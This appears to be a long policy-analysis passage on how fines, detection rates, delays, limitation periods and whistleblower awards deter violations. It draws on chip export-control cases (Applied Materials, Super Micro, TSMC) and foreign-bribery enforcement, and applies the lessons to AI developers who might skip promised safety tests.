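Applied asked for licenses, and while it waited, it began sending partly built ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, from Massachusetts to its subsidiary in South Korea. Workers there finished and tested the machines and shipped them to SMIC. The company's trade specialists believed this work made the machines Korean products and that no license was therefore needed. They had used a test from customs law that does not appear in the export regulations, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials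 Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied made 54 of these shipments. Prosecutors in Massachusetts subpoenaed it in August 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the 54 shipments and two attempted ones. BIS (2026) called this the maximum the law allows. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to a news report on SemiWiki.

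The $252 million fine was about 1 percent of Applied's revenue in fiscal 2022, and may have been smaller than what the company stood to gain. Applied expected to lose $112 million to $150 million in revenue a year if SMIC bought its ion implanters elsewhere, and estimated that losing SMIC as a customer would cost it more than $1 billion a year in total. If managers had broken the law deliberately to keep that business, even the certainty of that fine might not have deterred them.

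A fine based on the value of a sale does not account for this kind of gain, which an AI developer also seeks from an early launch.

BIS also ordered two audits and a three-year denial of export privileges, but suspended the denial as long as Applied paid the fine and completed the audits. Applied earned about 90 percent of its $25.8 billion in annual revenue abroad, so an actual denial could have cost it tens of billions of dollars and would have disrupted chip factories in friendly countries. A company of this size might reasonably doubt that BIS would impose one.

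The civil penalty for a mistake was nearly as large, relative to the sales at issue, as the one for concealment. Applied paid 2.0 times the value of those sales because its specialists misread a rule. Cadence, whose employees had hidden a customer's identity, received a civil penalty from BIS of 2.1 times the value. Cadence's heavier punishment came mostly from the criminal case, in which it had to plead guilty and give up $45 million.

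### Super Micro: billions of dollars of servers

The largest smuggling case so far concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and two other men. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretend to be their final user. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025.

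These are allegations, and Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The third defendant was still at large when prosecutors announced the case. They did not charge Super Micro, which has since cut ties with all three men.

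The case shows how an inspection can fail. In August 2025, when Super Micro sent auditors to check the servers, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They set out some of these replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection in December, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one box to another. A security camera recorded them. An inspector who only counts boxes would miss this kind of fraud, but turning on a few randomly chosen servers would have revealed it.

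### TSMC: a competitor's product as evidence

In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Huawei was on the US Entity List, and export controls had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it since 2020. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying the customer that had apparently placed the order on Huawei's behalf.

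Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, and CNAS wrote that June that the company was under investigation. By February 2026, BIS had imposed no fine that large, and its record was still the $300 million fine against Seagate.

The evidence for this discovery was inside a product that a laboratory could buy, so finding it took no informant or subpoena. If a developer skips a safety test, the released model contains no such evidence of it.

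### How long did punishment take?

The table shows the time from the first violation to a settlement or arrest. TSMC is missing because its case has no known outcome.

| Case | First violation | First known inquiry by the authorities | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | September 2015 | February 2021 | Settlement, July 2025 | 9 years 10 months |
| Applied Materials | November 2020 | August 2022 | Settlement, February 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
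| Super Micro (alleged) | October 2023 | By December 2025 | Arrests, March 2026 | 2 years 5 months |

In the two completed cases, much of the delay came after the authorities had started asking questions. Cadence settled almost four and a half years after its first subpoena, and Applied settled three and a half years after its own. To deter as well as an immediate fine, one that comes three and a half years later must be 40 percent larger at an annual discount rate of 10 percent, and two and a half times as large at 30 percent. The government could therefore deter violations considerably better by closing cases faster, even without finding more violations.

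Criminal cases against individuals seem to move faster once the authorities make arrests, though Sun's guilty plea came about three years after the alleged scheme began. The table also leaves out undetected violations.

### How much smuggling goes unnoticed?

In April 2026, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

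The first estimate starts from diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for unnoticed smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.

The second method starts from resale inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then raised the result to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

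The two results are close, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips and news reports appear in both. Epoch averaged the two results for its final estimate, which narrows the range by letting their errors partly cancel out. If both methods are wrong in the same direction, the true range is wider.

The biggest source of uncertainty in the diversion method is the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch assumed a median of 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. If known cases, after deductions for doubtful claims, amount to 130,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 520,000 if 25 percent of smuggling has been discovered, 1.3 million if 10 percent has, and about 160,000 if 80 percent has.

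The 25 percent is an informed guess and does not come from data on chips. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, for which it uses 33 percent. The fraud rate matches the estimate from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Epoch's figure therefore isn't separate evidence that about a quarter to a third of corporate violations come to light.

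The figure could also mislead a company about its own chances of being caught, because it measures the share of smuggled computing power that has surfaced, and two cases dominate that total. Super Micro makes up about half of the alleged H100-equivalents in Epoch's table. Most of the rest comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose chips reporters could not fully account for, though nobody has proved that those chips went to China. A dealer who sells a few dozen chips a month may run a much lower risk of being caught than the average suggests.

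A smuggling operation that surfaces may not lead to a penalty. Epoch counts cases reported only in newspapers, sometimes with a false name for the seller, so if its median is right, the detection probability must be lower than 25 percent.

### When does an illegal sale pay?

Suppose a manufacturer makes a profit of 40 cents on every dollar of an illegal sale and faces the maximum civil fine, twice the value of the sale. If p is the chance of punishment, the expected fine on each dollar is 2p. The sale stops being worthwhile when

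2p > 0.40, or p > 20 percent

Epoch found that chips resell in China for around 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys a server for $1 million and sells it for $1.5 million gains $500,000, before paying brokers and shippers. If the fine is twice the original price, the chance of punishment must exceed 25 percent for the expected fine to be larger than that gain. At a resale price of $2 million, the chance must exceed 50 percent.

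These are the requirements when the fine comes immediately. The table adds a delay of five years, a little less than Applied's.

| Seller | Gain per dollar of original price | Chance of punishment needed, no delay | With a five-year delay, 10% discount rate | With a five-year delay, 30% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with a 40% profit | $0.40 | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| Smuggler reselling at 1.5 times the price | $0.50 | 25% | 40% | 93% |
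| Smuggler reselling at twice the price | $1.00 | 50% | 81% | No chance is high enough |

If every smuggling operation that surfaced led to an immediate maximum fine, a 25 percent chance of surfacing, Epoch's median, would deter the manufacturer but not the smuggler. With a five-year delay, that chance is too low to deter any of the three sellers. If only half of the cases that surface end in a fine, the chance of punishment falls to 12.5 percent. At a 10 percent discount rate, the fine would then have to be about 5 times the value of the sale to deter the manufacturer and about 13 times to deter the smuggler who doubles the price.

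The chance of punishment needed for deterrence depends heavily on which transaction BIS uses to set the fine. If BIS used the smuggler's resale price, the maximum fine would be three to four times the original price, and a 17 to 25 percent chance of punishment would be enough if there were no delay. A court can also order a violator to hand over the proceeds. Cadence paid a total of about 3.1 times the value of its sales. With a penalty that large, only a 13 percent chance of punishment would be needed to deter a manufacturer with a 40 percent profit margin.

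Individuals also risk prison, which may worry a broker more than a fine. But many of the people involved live outside the United States, and selling restricted chips is legal within China, so American prosecutors may never reach them.

### Would higher fines or a longer time limit help?

Peters told Congress in February 2026 that the present fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Arithmetically, he is right, at least about profitable sales that BIS is unlikely to discover. He compared the fines with those for military goods, which can reach about $1.2 million per violation. But a bill that only raised the fixed amount from $374,000 to $1.2 million would make little difference to large cases, because fines can already reach twice the value of a sale, which is more than $1.2 million for any sale worth over $600,000. Applied's shipments averaged about $2.2 million each, so its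 fine would not have changed.

It would matter more if Congress raised the multiple, for example by allowing BIS to fine a company five times the value of a sale, or based the fine on the business the company was trying to protect. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* noted in September 2026 that pending legislation could raise fines further.

The ten-year limitation period that BIS has requested would replace a five-year federal limit, which can make slow cases harder to bring. Cadence agreed to pause the limitation period while prosecutors investigated. If it had refused, they would have had to bring charges much sooner or lose most of the case, since nearly all the illegal sales were more than five years old when it settled. BIS reached its agreement with Applied about six weeks before the fifth anniversary of the first completed shipment.

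With a longer period, a company could not have simply waited. But it might also let investigators take longer, and very late fines deter little. More investigators would probably help more. If they doubled the chance of punishment from 12.5 to 25 percent, the fine needed to deter the manufacturer would fall from 5.2 to 2.6 times the value of the sale, not far above the current limit. The administration asked Congress to increase the export enforcement budget by 123 percent for 2026, which would cost about $107 million a year, less than Cadence paid. Congress has provided some additional money. CNAS also recommends paying informants, as the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would do.

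Larger fines and more investigators would do little about a company that thinks it is obeying the law. Applied had a compliance department and had sought more than 1,100 licenses, but it needed someone to tell its specialists that they were using the wrong test. The threat of a large fine gives a company a reason to ask how the rules apply, but the government also has to be willing to answer. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry while it concentrates on enforcement. However, BIS answered more phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025 than in the year before.

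### Have the larger penalties changed behavior?

The penalties of 2025 and 2026 were for decisions that Cadence and Applied made between 2015 and 2022, when they could not have known how strict BIS would later become. If enforcement now deters more violations, the effect will be on sales that companies have considered since mid-2025, and many violations from that period would not come to light until 2028 or later.

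According to the Super Micro indictment, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement in August 2025 about other arrests for chip smuggling (Fortune, 2026). Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis and carried on. If this is true, knowing that others had been arrested did not deter him. But indictments don't show how often such news deters people, because anyone who read it and quit would not appear in one.

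Further arrests are just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). A rise in cases could mean that smuggling is growing, that investigators are catching a larger share of it, or both.

Epoch estimates that smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from the smuggling of more powerful chips, since the number of chips grew only from about 169,000 to 280,000. The ban on the H20 also gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy from smugglers. Smuggling might have grown faster without the additional enforcement, and most of the largest penalties and arrests came too late to have had much effect. Epoch thinks the recent disruption of several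 major operations may reduce smuggling.

Chip prices in China could provide better evidence. Smugglers who think they are more likely to go to prison will want more money for the risk, so the gap between the resale price and the manufacturer's price should widen. A wider gap could also mean that demand has grown, so researchers would need to know how many chips are arriving as well. If prices rise while fewer chips arrive, enforcement is a likely cause, although a shortage of chips to smuggle would have the same effect.

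BIS could also learn a lot from its own inspections. It has every reason to visit the buyers it finds most suspicious, so the share of visits that uncover a problem depends on how well it picks its targets. If it chose a few hundred of its roughly 1,800 annual checks at random and published how often the goods were missing, a fall in that rate would be fairly direct evidence that fewer buyers were diverting goods. Inspectors would have to confirm that the servers work, since a buyer could fill a warehouse with replicas. CNAS proposes software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, which would make the checks cheaper and make it much harder to pass off replicas as real servers.

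## What does the enforcement of foreign bribery law show?

BIS became strict too recently for anyone to know whether exporters now behave better. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) is almost fifty years old, so economists have had time to estimate what companies gained by breaking it, how often they got away with it, and what they changed when enforcement grew. President Trump's suspension of new cases in 2025 also gives some evidence of how much a delayed penalty depends on politics.

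### From one case a year to billion-dollar settlements

Congress passed the FCPA after the Watergate investigations revealed that many corporations kept secret funds to win favor with officials. Encouraged by an offer of amnesty, more than 400 companies then admitted to illicit payments totaling over $300 million (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, *Foreign Bribery*, 2017).

The act forbids bribes to foreign officials and requires companies with securities registered in the United States to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls that can detect improper payments. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil ones against listed companies.

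The accounting rules are very useful to the government because it can establish a civil violation of them without proving intent. According to *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020), they have supported more successful cases against listed companies since 2005 than the ban on bribery itself. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep records of every promised test. A developer without records would then be liable even if nobody could prove that it had skipped the test.

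For decades the US government rarely enforced the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Christensen and colleagues count 53 successful prosecutions from 1977 to 2004, almost none of them against foreign companies. They count more than 300 successful prosecutions in the following 15 years. Other countries had become more willing to help after the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, signed a convention against foreign bribery in 1997. Prosecutors had also begun to use deferred prosecution agreements, in which they drop the charges if the company pays a penalty and commits no further offenses for a set period.

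In two of the largest cases, Siemens paid American and German authorities $1.6 billion in 2008 and Goldman Sachs paid several governments $2.9 billion in 2020 (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, *Making Bribery Profitable Again*, 2025). In 2024, the last full year before the suspension, 15 corporate cases brought in more than $1.7 billion (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments*, 2025).

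### Did bribery pay?

Karpoff and colleagues collected all 143 foreign bribery actions that the Justice Department and the SEC brought against listed companies between 1978 and May 2013. Share prices were available for 140 of them.

The researchers estimated the value of the business that a company won with bribes by starting with the government's estimate of the benefit, which officials calculate to set fines and disgorgement. They converted this accounting figure to a market value by multiplying it by the ratio of the company's stock-market value to its book value, then expressed the result as a share of the company's market value. As a check, they looked at 62 cases in which the company had publicly announced the project. Share prices rose by an average of 3.3 percent on the announcement, close to the 3.1 percent that the main method implied.

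They measured the cost of punishment from fines, legal bills and the fall in the company's share price as the news came out. They subtracted the direct costs and the effect of correcting false accounts from that fall, and counted the rest as lost reputation. The table gives the averages as percentages of the company's market value.

| | All 140 companies | 127 without financial fraud charges | 13 also charged with financial fraud |
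|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 3.25 | 3.15 | 4.25 |
| Bribe | 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| Fines, disgorgement and settlements | 1.56 | 1.06 | 6.44 |
| Investigation, lawyers and monitors | 1.71 | 1.60 | 2.87 |
| Correction of false accounts | 0.78 | 0.52 | 3.30 |
| Lost reputation | 1.01 | −0.81 (not significant) | 18.79 |
| Net result after punishment | −2.39 | 0.42 | −29.89 |

Companies caught bribing but not charged with financial fraud made a small net gain on average. The average loss for the whole group comes from the 13 companies that were also charged with financial fraud, which generally had little to do with the bribes.

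Market value fell by an average of 5.4 percent, and fines made up less than a third of that loss. The rest was mostly legal costs and, in the fraud cases, lost reputation. Investors and customers seem to have punished companies that deceived them but not companies that had only bribed somebody else. If an AI developer's violations became public, customers might overlook a skipped biological-weapons test that did them no harm, but investors who had relied on a false safety report would have more reason to leave.

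### How likely was a bribing company to be caught?

Most companies that pay bribes never appear in an enforcement record, so Karpoff and colleagues had to estimate how many companies paid them. They studied 6,857 companies with foreign sales between 1975 and 2010, of which the government had charged 108. They used a statistical model to identify what the 108 had in common during their years of bribery. These companies tended to be large and indebted, spend heavily on research, and operate in many countries, particularly corrupt ones.

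The model then gave every company a score for every year. The economists classified a company as a briber if its score stayed above a threshold for five years in a row, since five years was the typical length of a known scheme. They chose the threshold by weighing known bribers that the model missed against uncharged companies that it flagged. This produced 1,567 presumed bribers, or 22.9 percent of the companies, and the government had charged 100 of them:

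100 / 1,567 = 6.4 percent

This is the chance that a bribing company faced an enforcement action at any time in the 36 years the calculation covers, although a short summary by Karpoff and colleagues describes it as the chance in any given year. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 0.7 percent a year, lower than the 1 percent used earlier for a well-hidden violation of an AI law.

Before knowing whether the authorities would find out, the average company in the sample could therefore expect to gain 3.25 percent of its market value from the project and lose 0.58 percent to the bribe and 0.32 percent to punishment, for a net gain of 2.35 percent. The expected loss to punishment is 6.4 percent of an average total loss of 5.06 percent.

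### How much larger would penalties have to be?

A detection probability of 6.4 percent implies a penalty multiplier of almost 16. Companies that the government caught lost about 1.9 times their gain net of the bribe, so total penalties would have to be 8.3 times as large to make bribery unprofitable on average. The government controls only fines and the cost of monitors, which together averaged 1.74 percent of a company's market value. If everything else stayed the same, these would have to rise 22-fold, to 38.5 percent of market value. Alternatively, if penalties stayed the same, the detection probability would have to rise to 52.8 percent.

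Global Anticorruption Blog's *Should FCPA Sanctions Be Nine Times Larger* discusses an earlier draft with similar results and calls the required increase in detection clearly unrealistic. A fine of more than a third of a company's value is hardly more realistic, for the reasons given earlier. Raising both detection and penalties would be easier. If the government caught 20 percent of bribing companies, total penalties would have to be only 2.6 times as large.

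The estimate that penalties would have to be 8.3 times as large depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the 1,467 companies that the model flagged and the government never charged paid bribes, which nobody has shown. They resemble companies that prosecutors charge, but prosecutors may prefer to charge large companies that operate in countries notorious for bribery. The model also flagged most of the companies that the government charged in the following three years, but this shows only that it predicts charges well. If half of the 1,467 were innocent, the detection probability would be 12 percent and penalties would have to be 4.4 times as large.

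The calculation also counts the project's whole value as a gain from the bribe, although an honest bid might have won some of the contracts. Suppose that a bribe raised the chance of winning from 50 percent to certainty. The bribe would then be worth half of the project's value, and penalties would need to be 3.2 times as large at the original detection probability, or 1.7 times as large with both changes. The finding that bribery paid depends less on these assumptions than the estimate of how much penalties must rise does. Even if the bribe is worth only half of the project's value, bribery remains profitable until the detection probability reaches about 21 percent.

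Averages also hide how much the cases differ. The median project was worth 0.08 percent of the company's market value, the median bribe was 0.03 percent, and the median direct cost of punishment was 1.21 percent. A company with all three medians would expect to roughly break even before it knew whether it would be caught. *What determines the return to bribery*, by Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis, reports a similar result from 195 cases around the world. It measures the gain as the rise in the value of a company's shares when it won the contract, minus the bribe. The average gain was $122 million, but a few huge contracts account for most of that, and the median was close to zero.

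The penalties thus seem to have been too small mainly for the most valuable projects. High-value cases also matter most for AI, since a developer is most likely to skip a test when the head start is very valuable.

Finally, the sample includes only companies that decided to bribe, so it misses any that calculated that bribery would be unprofitable and stayed honest. Karpoff and colleagues also leave out the prison terms of 31 individuals, which averaged 15 months and may have frightened managers at other companies.

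### Did companies change their behavior anyway?

Christensen and colleagues used the large increase in enforcement in the mid-2000s to study how companies responded. They compared companies based in OECD countries other than the United States. American prosecutors could reach some of these companies because they had an American stock listing or American operations. After enforcement increased, the companies that prosecutors could reach cut their capital spending in highly corrupt countries by about 16 percent more than the others did.

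Companies that kept investing became more careful. Companies subject to the FCPA lengthened their reviews of takeover targets in highly corrupt countries by about 43 days, or 34 percent, relative to other buyers. Companies already operating in such countries reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, by 7.5 percentage points, relative to companies without operations there.

None of these measures is a direct count of bribes. Some of the lost investment was probably honest business that had become too expensive to vet, and the data on weak controls come from companies' own reports. But the changes are what one would expect if companies took the threat of enforcement seriously, and they came in years when the average briber still seems to have made money. A penalty too small to deter companies with more to gain from bribery could still deter those with less to gain.

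Investors reacted to Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 before anyone had paid a penalty under it. In a study by Zeume (2017), British companies with operations in corrupt countries lost value when the law passed, and competitors without British ties gained. In an example from Cheung and colleagues, a company with six subsidiaries in Britain and one in Russia lost about 0.7 percent more of its value than a company with all seven in Britain. British companies later opened fewer subsidiaries and made fewer acquisitions outside the OECD, according to Christensen and colleagues.

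The loss could reflect profits that depended on bribes, the cost of compliance, or both. Either way, investors must have expected Britain to enforce the new law.

### How long does punishment take?

In 2014 the OECD analyzed 427 foreign bribery cases that members of its anti-bribery convention had concluded since 1999. Rohde and Tidman (2015) report that the average time from the last criminal act to the final sanction rose from two years in 1999 to 7.3 years in 2013. Almost half of the cases took five to ten years, and some took up to 15, according to Global Compliance News' *OECD's Foreign Bribery Report Released* (2014). The OECD suggested that cases were taking longer because schemes had become more sophisticated and more individuals were insisting on a trial.

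Part of the increase may simply reflect how new the laws were. Most of the convention's members outlawed foreign bribery only around 1999, so the earliest cases under the new laws had to involve recent crimes. The later figure is therefore the better guide, though it still omits cases that were unfinished in 2013.

The 7.3-year wait is also measured from the last bribe. The schemes in Karpoff and colleagues' sample lasted more than five years on average, so a company might be penalized for its first bribe 12 or 13 years after paying it. Their calculation does not discount the penalty for delay. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a wait of 7.3 years halves the weight of a penalty, which would raise the necessary increase from 8.3-fold to almost 17-fold. At 30 percent, it would be about 56-fold.

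Slow cases can also run out of time. Italy gave its prosecutors only five years to bring cases against companies, and many cases lapsed as a result, according to the National Law Review. In one, the individuals faced prosecution but the company did not.

The case of BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company in Oklahoma, shows how different the delay before punishment can be for a company and its staff. BizJet's managers bribed officials in Mexico, Panama and Brazil from about 2004 to March 2010, sometimes through a shell company that the sales manager, Jald Jensen, ran from home. BizJet itself reported the bribes to the government and settled in March 2012 for $11.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Former Executives of Lufthansa Subsidiary Bizjet Charged with Foreign Bribery*.

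Two managers pleaded guilty in January 2012 and cooperated. One faced a recommended sentence of nine to ten years but received probation with eight months of home detention. Police in Amsterdam arrested the former chief executive in 2014, and a court sentenced him to time served and a $15,000 fine, as A&O Shearman's *United States v. Peter DuBois* records.

Jensen remained a fugitive until May 2026, when Interpol and Panama's border service caught him, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). He pleaded guilty at the end of October, more than 14 years after the company settled and 16 years after the last bribe. His flight caused most of that delay, since prosecutors had indicted him within two years of the last bribe. The company's case moved unusually fast because it had confessed. An AI developer that does not confess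 should expect a delay closer to the OECD average.

### What happened when the government stopped?

On February 10, 2025, President Trump signed an order that barred the Justice Department from opening new FCPA investigations or enforcement actions for 180 days and required it to revise its priorities. He argued that the FCPA put American companies at a disadvantage, but the law did not change.

Crippa and colleagues used the surprise to find out what investors thought enforcement was worth. They studied 261 companies that had faced an FCPA investigation or enforcement action and whose shares traded in the United States. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so the researchers needed to know how each company's shares would have moved without the order.

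They began with 411 companies in the S&P 500 index that had never been the target of an FCPA case. For each of the 261 companies, an algorithm chose the companies among the 411 whose shares had most closely tracked that company's shares over a period ending five days before the order. They used the movements of the chosen shares on February 10 to predict the company's return that day. The "abnormal" return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

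Shares in the 261 companies did better than predicted by an average of 0.69 percentage points that day. This was worth about $160 million to the average company, roughly the size of an average FCPA fine, and $39 billion to all 261 together. The gain was much larger for 12 companies known to be under investigation at the time. By the end of the week, their shares had risen 4.2 percentage points more than predicted.

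One explanation is that the order let all multinationals spend less on compliance. To test this, Crippa and colleagues repeated the analysis for 236 companies of similar size, industry and foreign presence that had never faced an FCPA case, and found that their shares did not respond to the order.

This is good evidence that investors expected the companies most exposed to the FCPA to profit from weaker enforcement. It does not show that anyone paid more bribes. Investors may have expected profits from future bribes, savings on fines and legal bills for past ones, or both, and the evidence does not separate the two. The 12 companies under investigation obviously stood to benefit from the savings. Shares in both groups of companies had also risen unexpectedly on February 4, when a new attorney general took office, so other news can clearly move them. If something else favored past targets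 on February 10, the method would attribute its effect to the order.

The size of the effect is another reason for some caution. Karpoff and colleagues' estimates imply that a bribing company expected to lose only about 0.3 percent of its value to punishment, less than half of the one-day gain. Past targets may face a higher risk than other companies, since in more than 40 percent of cases the government brings another action against the same company within ten years. But Crippa and colleagues, using a different method, put the average gain after a month at $6.5 billion per company. For 261 companies that would be $1.7 trillion, about a thousand times what all companies paid in FCPA cases in 2024, so most of it must have had some other cause.

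### Enforcement since the pause

The Justice Department issued new guidelines in June 2025 and began bringing cases again. The department's two aims are to protect American businesses and pursue individual violators, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *A Typical Bribery Fact Pattern Leads to a Quick Guilty Verdict*. The article describes one of the first new cases, against a Mexican citizen.

Several other people have gone to prison or await sentencing. In December 2025 a court sentenced a chief executive to eight years over bribes in Honduras (Willkie, 2025). In September 2026 a former trader at the commodities company Vitol received four years in prison, almost six years after the company itself settled, according to MLex's *Former Vitol trader sentenced to 4 years in prison*. In October a former executive of a security-printing company pleaded guilty over a scheme involving a Brazilian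 contract from 2008.

So the act is still being enforced against managers. These convictions are weaker evidence about companies, and most of them concern bribes and investigations from before the pause. In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) argues that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement. If they have, the main effect will be cases that nobody opens, and given the usual delay, it may not be measurable until the 2030s.

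Other countries are unlikely to fill the gap. Crippa and colleagues found that American authorities brought 59 percent of the world's foreign bribery cases against companies between 2000 and 2018. Sixteen members of the OECD convention have never reported a sanction for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026).

### Penalties that depend on a later government

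The case of Charles Hunter Hobson, a former vice president of the coal company Corsa, spanned three presidential terms from the first bribes to the verdict, and nobody could have predicted its course when the scheme began. A colleague admitted that their scheme to bribe Egyptian officials ran from about 2018 to 2020, during Trump's first term. Prosecutors charged Hobson in March 2022, under President Biden (Willkie, 2026). The February 2025 order put the case on hold, the Justice Department let it proceed that April, and a jury convicted him in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FCPA Is Still at Work* (2026).

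The delay between the last bribe and the sanction averages 7.3 years, so at least one new presidential term will begin in that time, and usually two. The expected penalty therefore depends on governments elected after the bribe. If each new term brings a one-in-four chance that the government drops the case, two new terms reduce the expected penalty by 44 percent, before any discount for the delay itself.

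However, a pause in enforcement is not necessarily an amnesty. Under the five-year federal limitation period, someone who paid a bribe in March 2025 can be charged until March 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. Long limitation periods therefore have a benefit that the earlier calculations left out, because they assumed uninterrupted enforcement.

Suppose a developer skips its test just as a government that refuses to enforce the law begins a four-year term. The detection rate is 5 percent a year and the discount rate 10 percent, as before. If violations that come to light during those four years go unpunished, the penalty multiplier rises from 5.7 to 39 with a five-year limitation period, but only from 3.9 to 9.2 with a ten-year one. If the next government punishes all of those violations as soon as it takes office, the multiplier is 6.8 with the five-year period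 and 4.3 with the ten-year one. Whether it can do so depends largely on whether somebody preserves the evidence in the meantime.

AI developers face the same uncertainty about whether three elected attorneys general will stay interested in enforcement, and about whether Congress will override the state laws. But a developer that sells its models in Europe also has to consider the European Commission, which American voters can't influence. All four enforcers are less likely to lose interest than any one of them.

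## Do rewards for whistleblowers deter violations?

A whistleblower award would give each of the few dozen employees who know about the skipped biological-weapons test a financial reason to tell the authorities. Managers who expect this have more reason to run the test.

### Why does each extra witness add risk?

Suppose 30 employees know about the missing test, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting it and being believed. Together they add about 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of detection. If audits and accidents add another 2, the total is the 5 percent used in the earlier calculations.

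If an award tripled each employee's chance of reporting, the detection rate would rise to 11 percent. With a 10 percent discount rate and a five-year limitation period, the penalty multiplier would fall from 5.7 to 2.9, and the penalty needed to deter a $200 million gain would fall from $1.1 billion to about $590 million. For a company that discounts at 30 percent, the multiplier would fall from 8.5 to 4.3.

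This assumes that employees decide independently, but each may wait for a colleague to go first, especially if reporting is risky. Awards can reduce this waiting because they usually go only to people who provide information the authorities don't already have. An employee who waits may lose the award to a colleague, so reports should arrive sooner as well as more often.

The developer could tell fewer people, but somebody has to design and run the test, and whoever approves the release is supposed to read the results. Staff who are suddenly left out may start asking questions. If each of the 30 could expect $1 million from reporting, buying everyone's silence might cost the developer up to $30 million, and the payments would be further evidence against it.

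### What does an employee stand to gain and lose?

An employee who cared only about money would report if

s × A / (1 + r)^T > C

Here A is the award, s is the chance of receiving it, T is the number of years until payment and r is the employee's discount rate. C is the expected cost of reporting, which includes lost pay, career damage and the loss of unvested equity (promised shares that employees forfeit if they leave too early).

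Suppose a senior researcher has $4 million in unvested shares and a 50 percent chance of losing them after reporting. The expected loss, C, is then $2 million, not counting lost salary. If the researcher has a 25 percent chance of an award, would wait five years for it and discounts at 10 percent a year, the award must exceed about $13 million to offset that loss. An award of 30 percent of the penalty would reach that amount only if the penalty were at least $43 million.

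The required award is much smaller for someone who has already left and whose shares have vested. If reporting would cost a former employee $100,000, an award of about $640,000 is enough. Conscience also lowers the required award. If the senior researcher would give up $1.5 million to do the right thing, an award of about $3.2 million is enough to make up for the remaining $500,000.

Anonymity and protection from retaliation act on the other side of the formula by reducing C. But if only 30 people knew about a test, the author of an anonymous report about it may still be identified fairly quickly.

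### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the best-known American award program for whistleblowers, which the SEC runs. The SEC pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. They receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

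The agency presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if this is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the person. In other cases, it considers how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped investigators. It pays more to people who also used their company's internal reporting system, and less to those who took part in the misconduct or waited unreasonably long to report it. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

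In fiscal 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each. It denied awards to 275 others, so about 15 percent of the people who received a final decision got an award. That rate covers only people who claimed a share of an existing penalty, and most tips never lead to one. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people.

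Dividing 48 awards by 27,000 tips would give a poor estimate of s for an AI researcher who has the relevant emails, because many tips contain nothing useful and most of the 2025 awards were for tips from earlier years. But s is still well below one for a truthful informant, because the authorities have to investigate, win and collect the money. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower had identified important witnesses and documents and helped SEC staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing at the time, because it had not yet collected any money.

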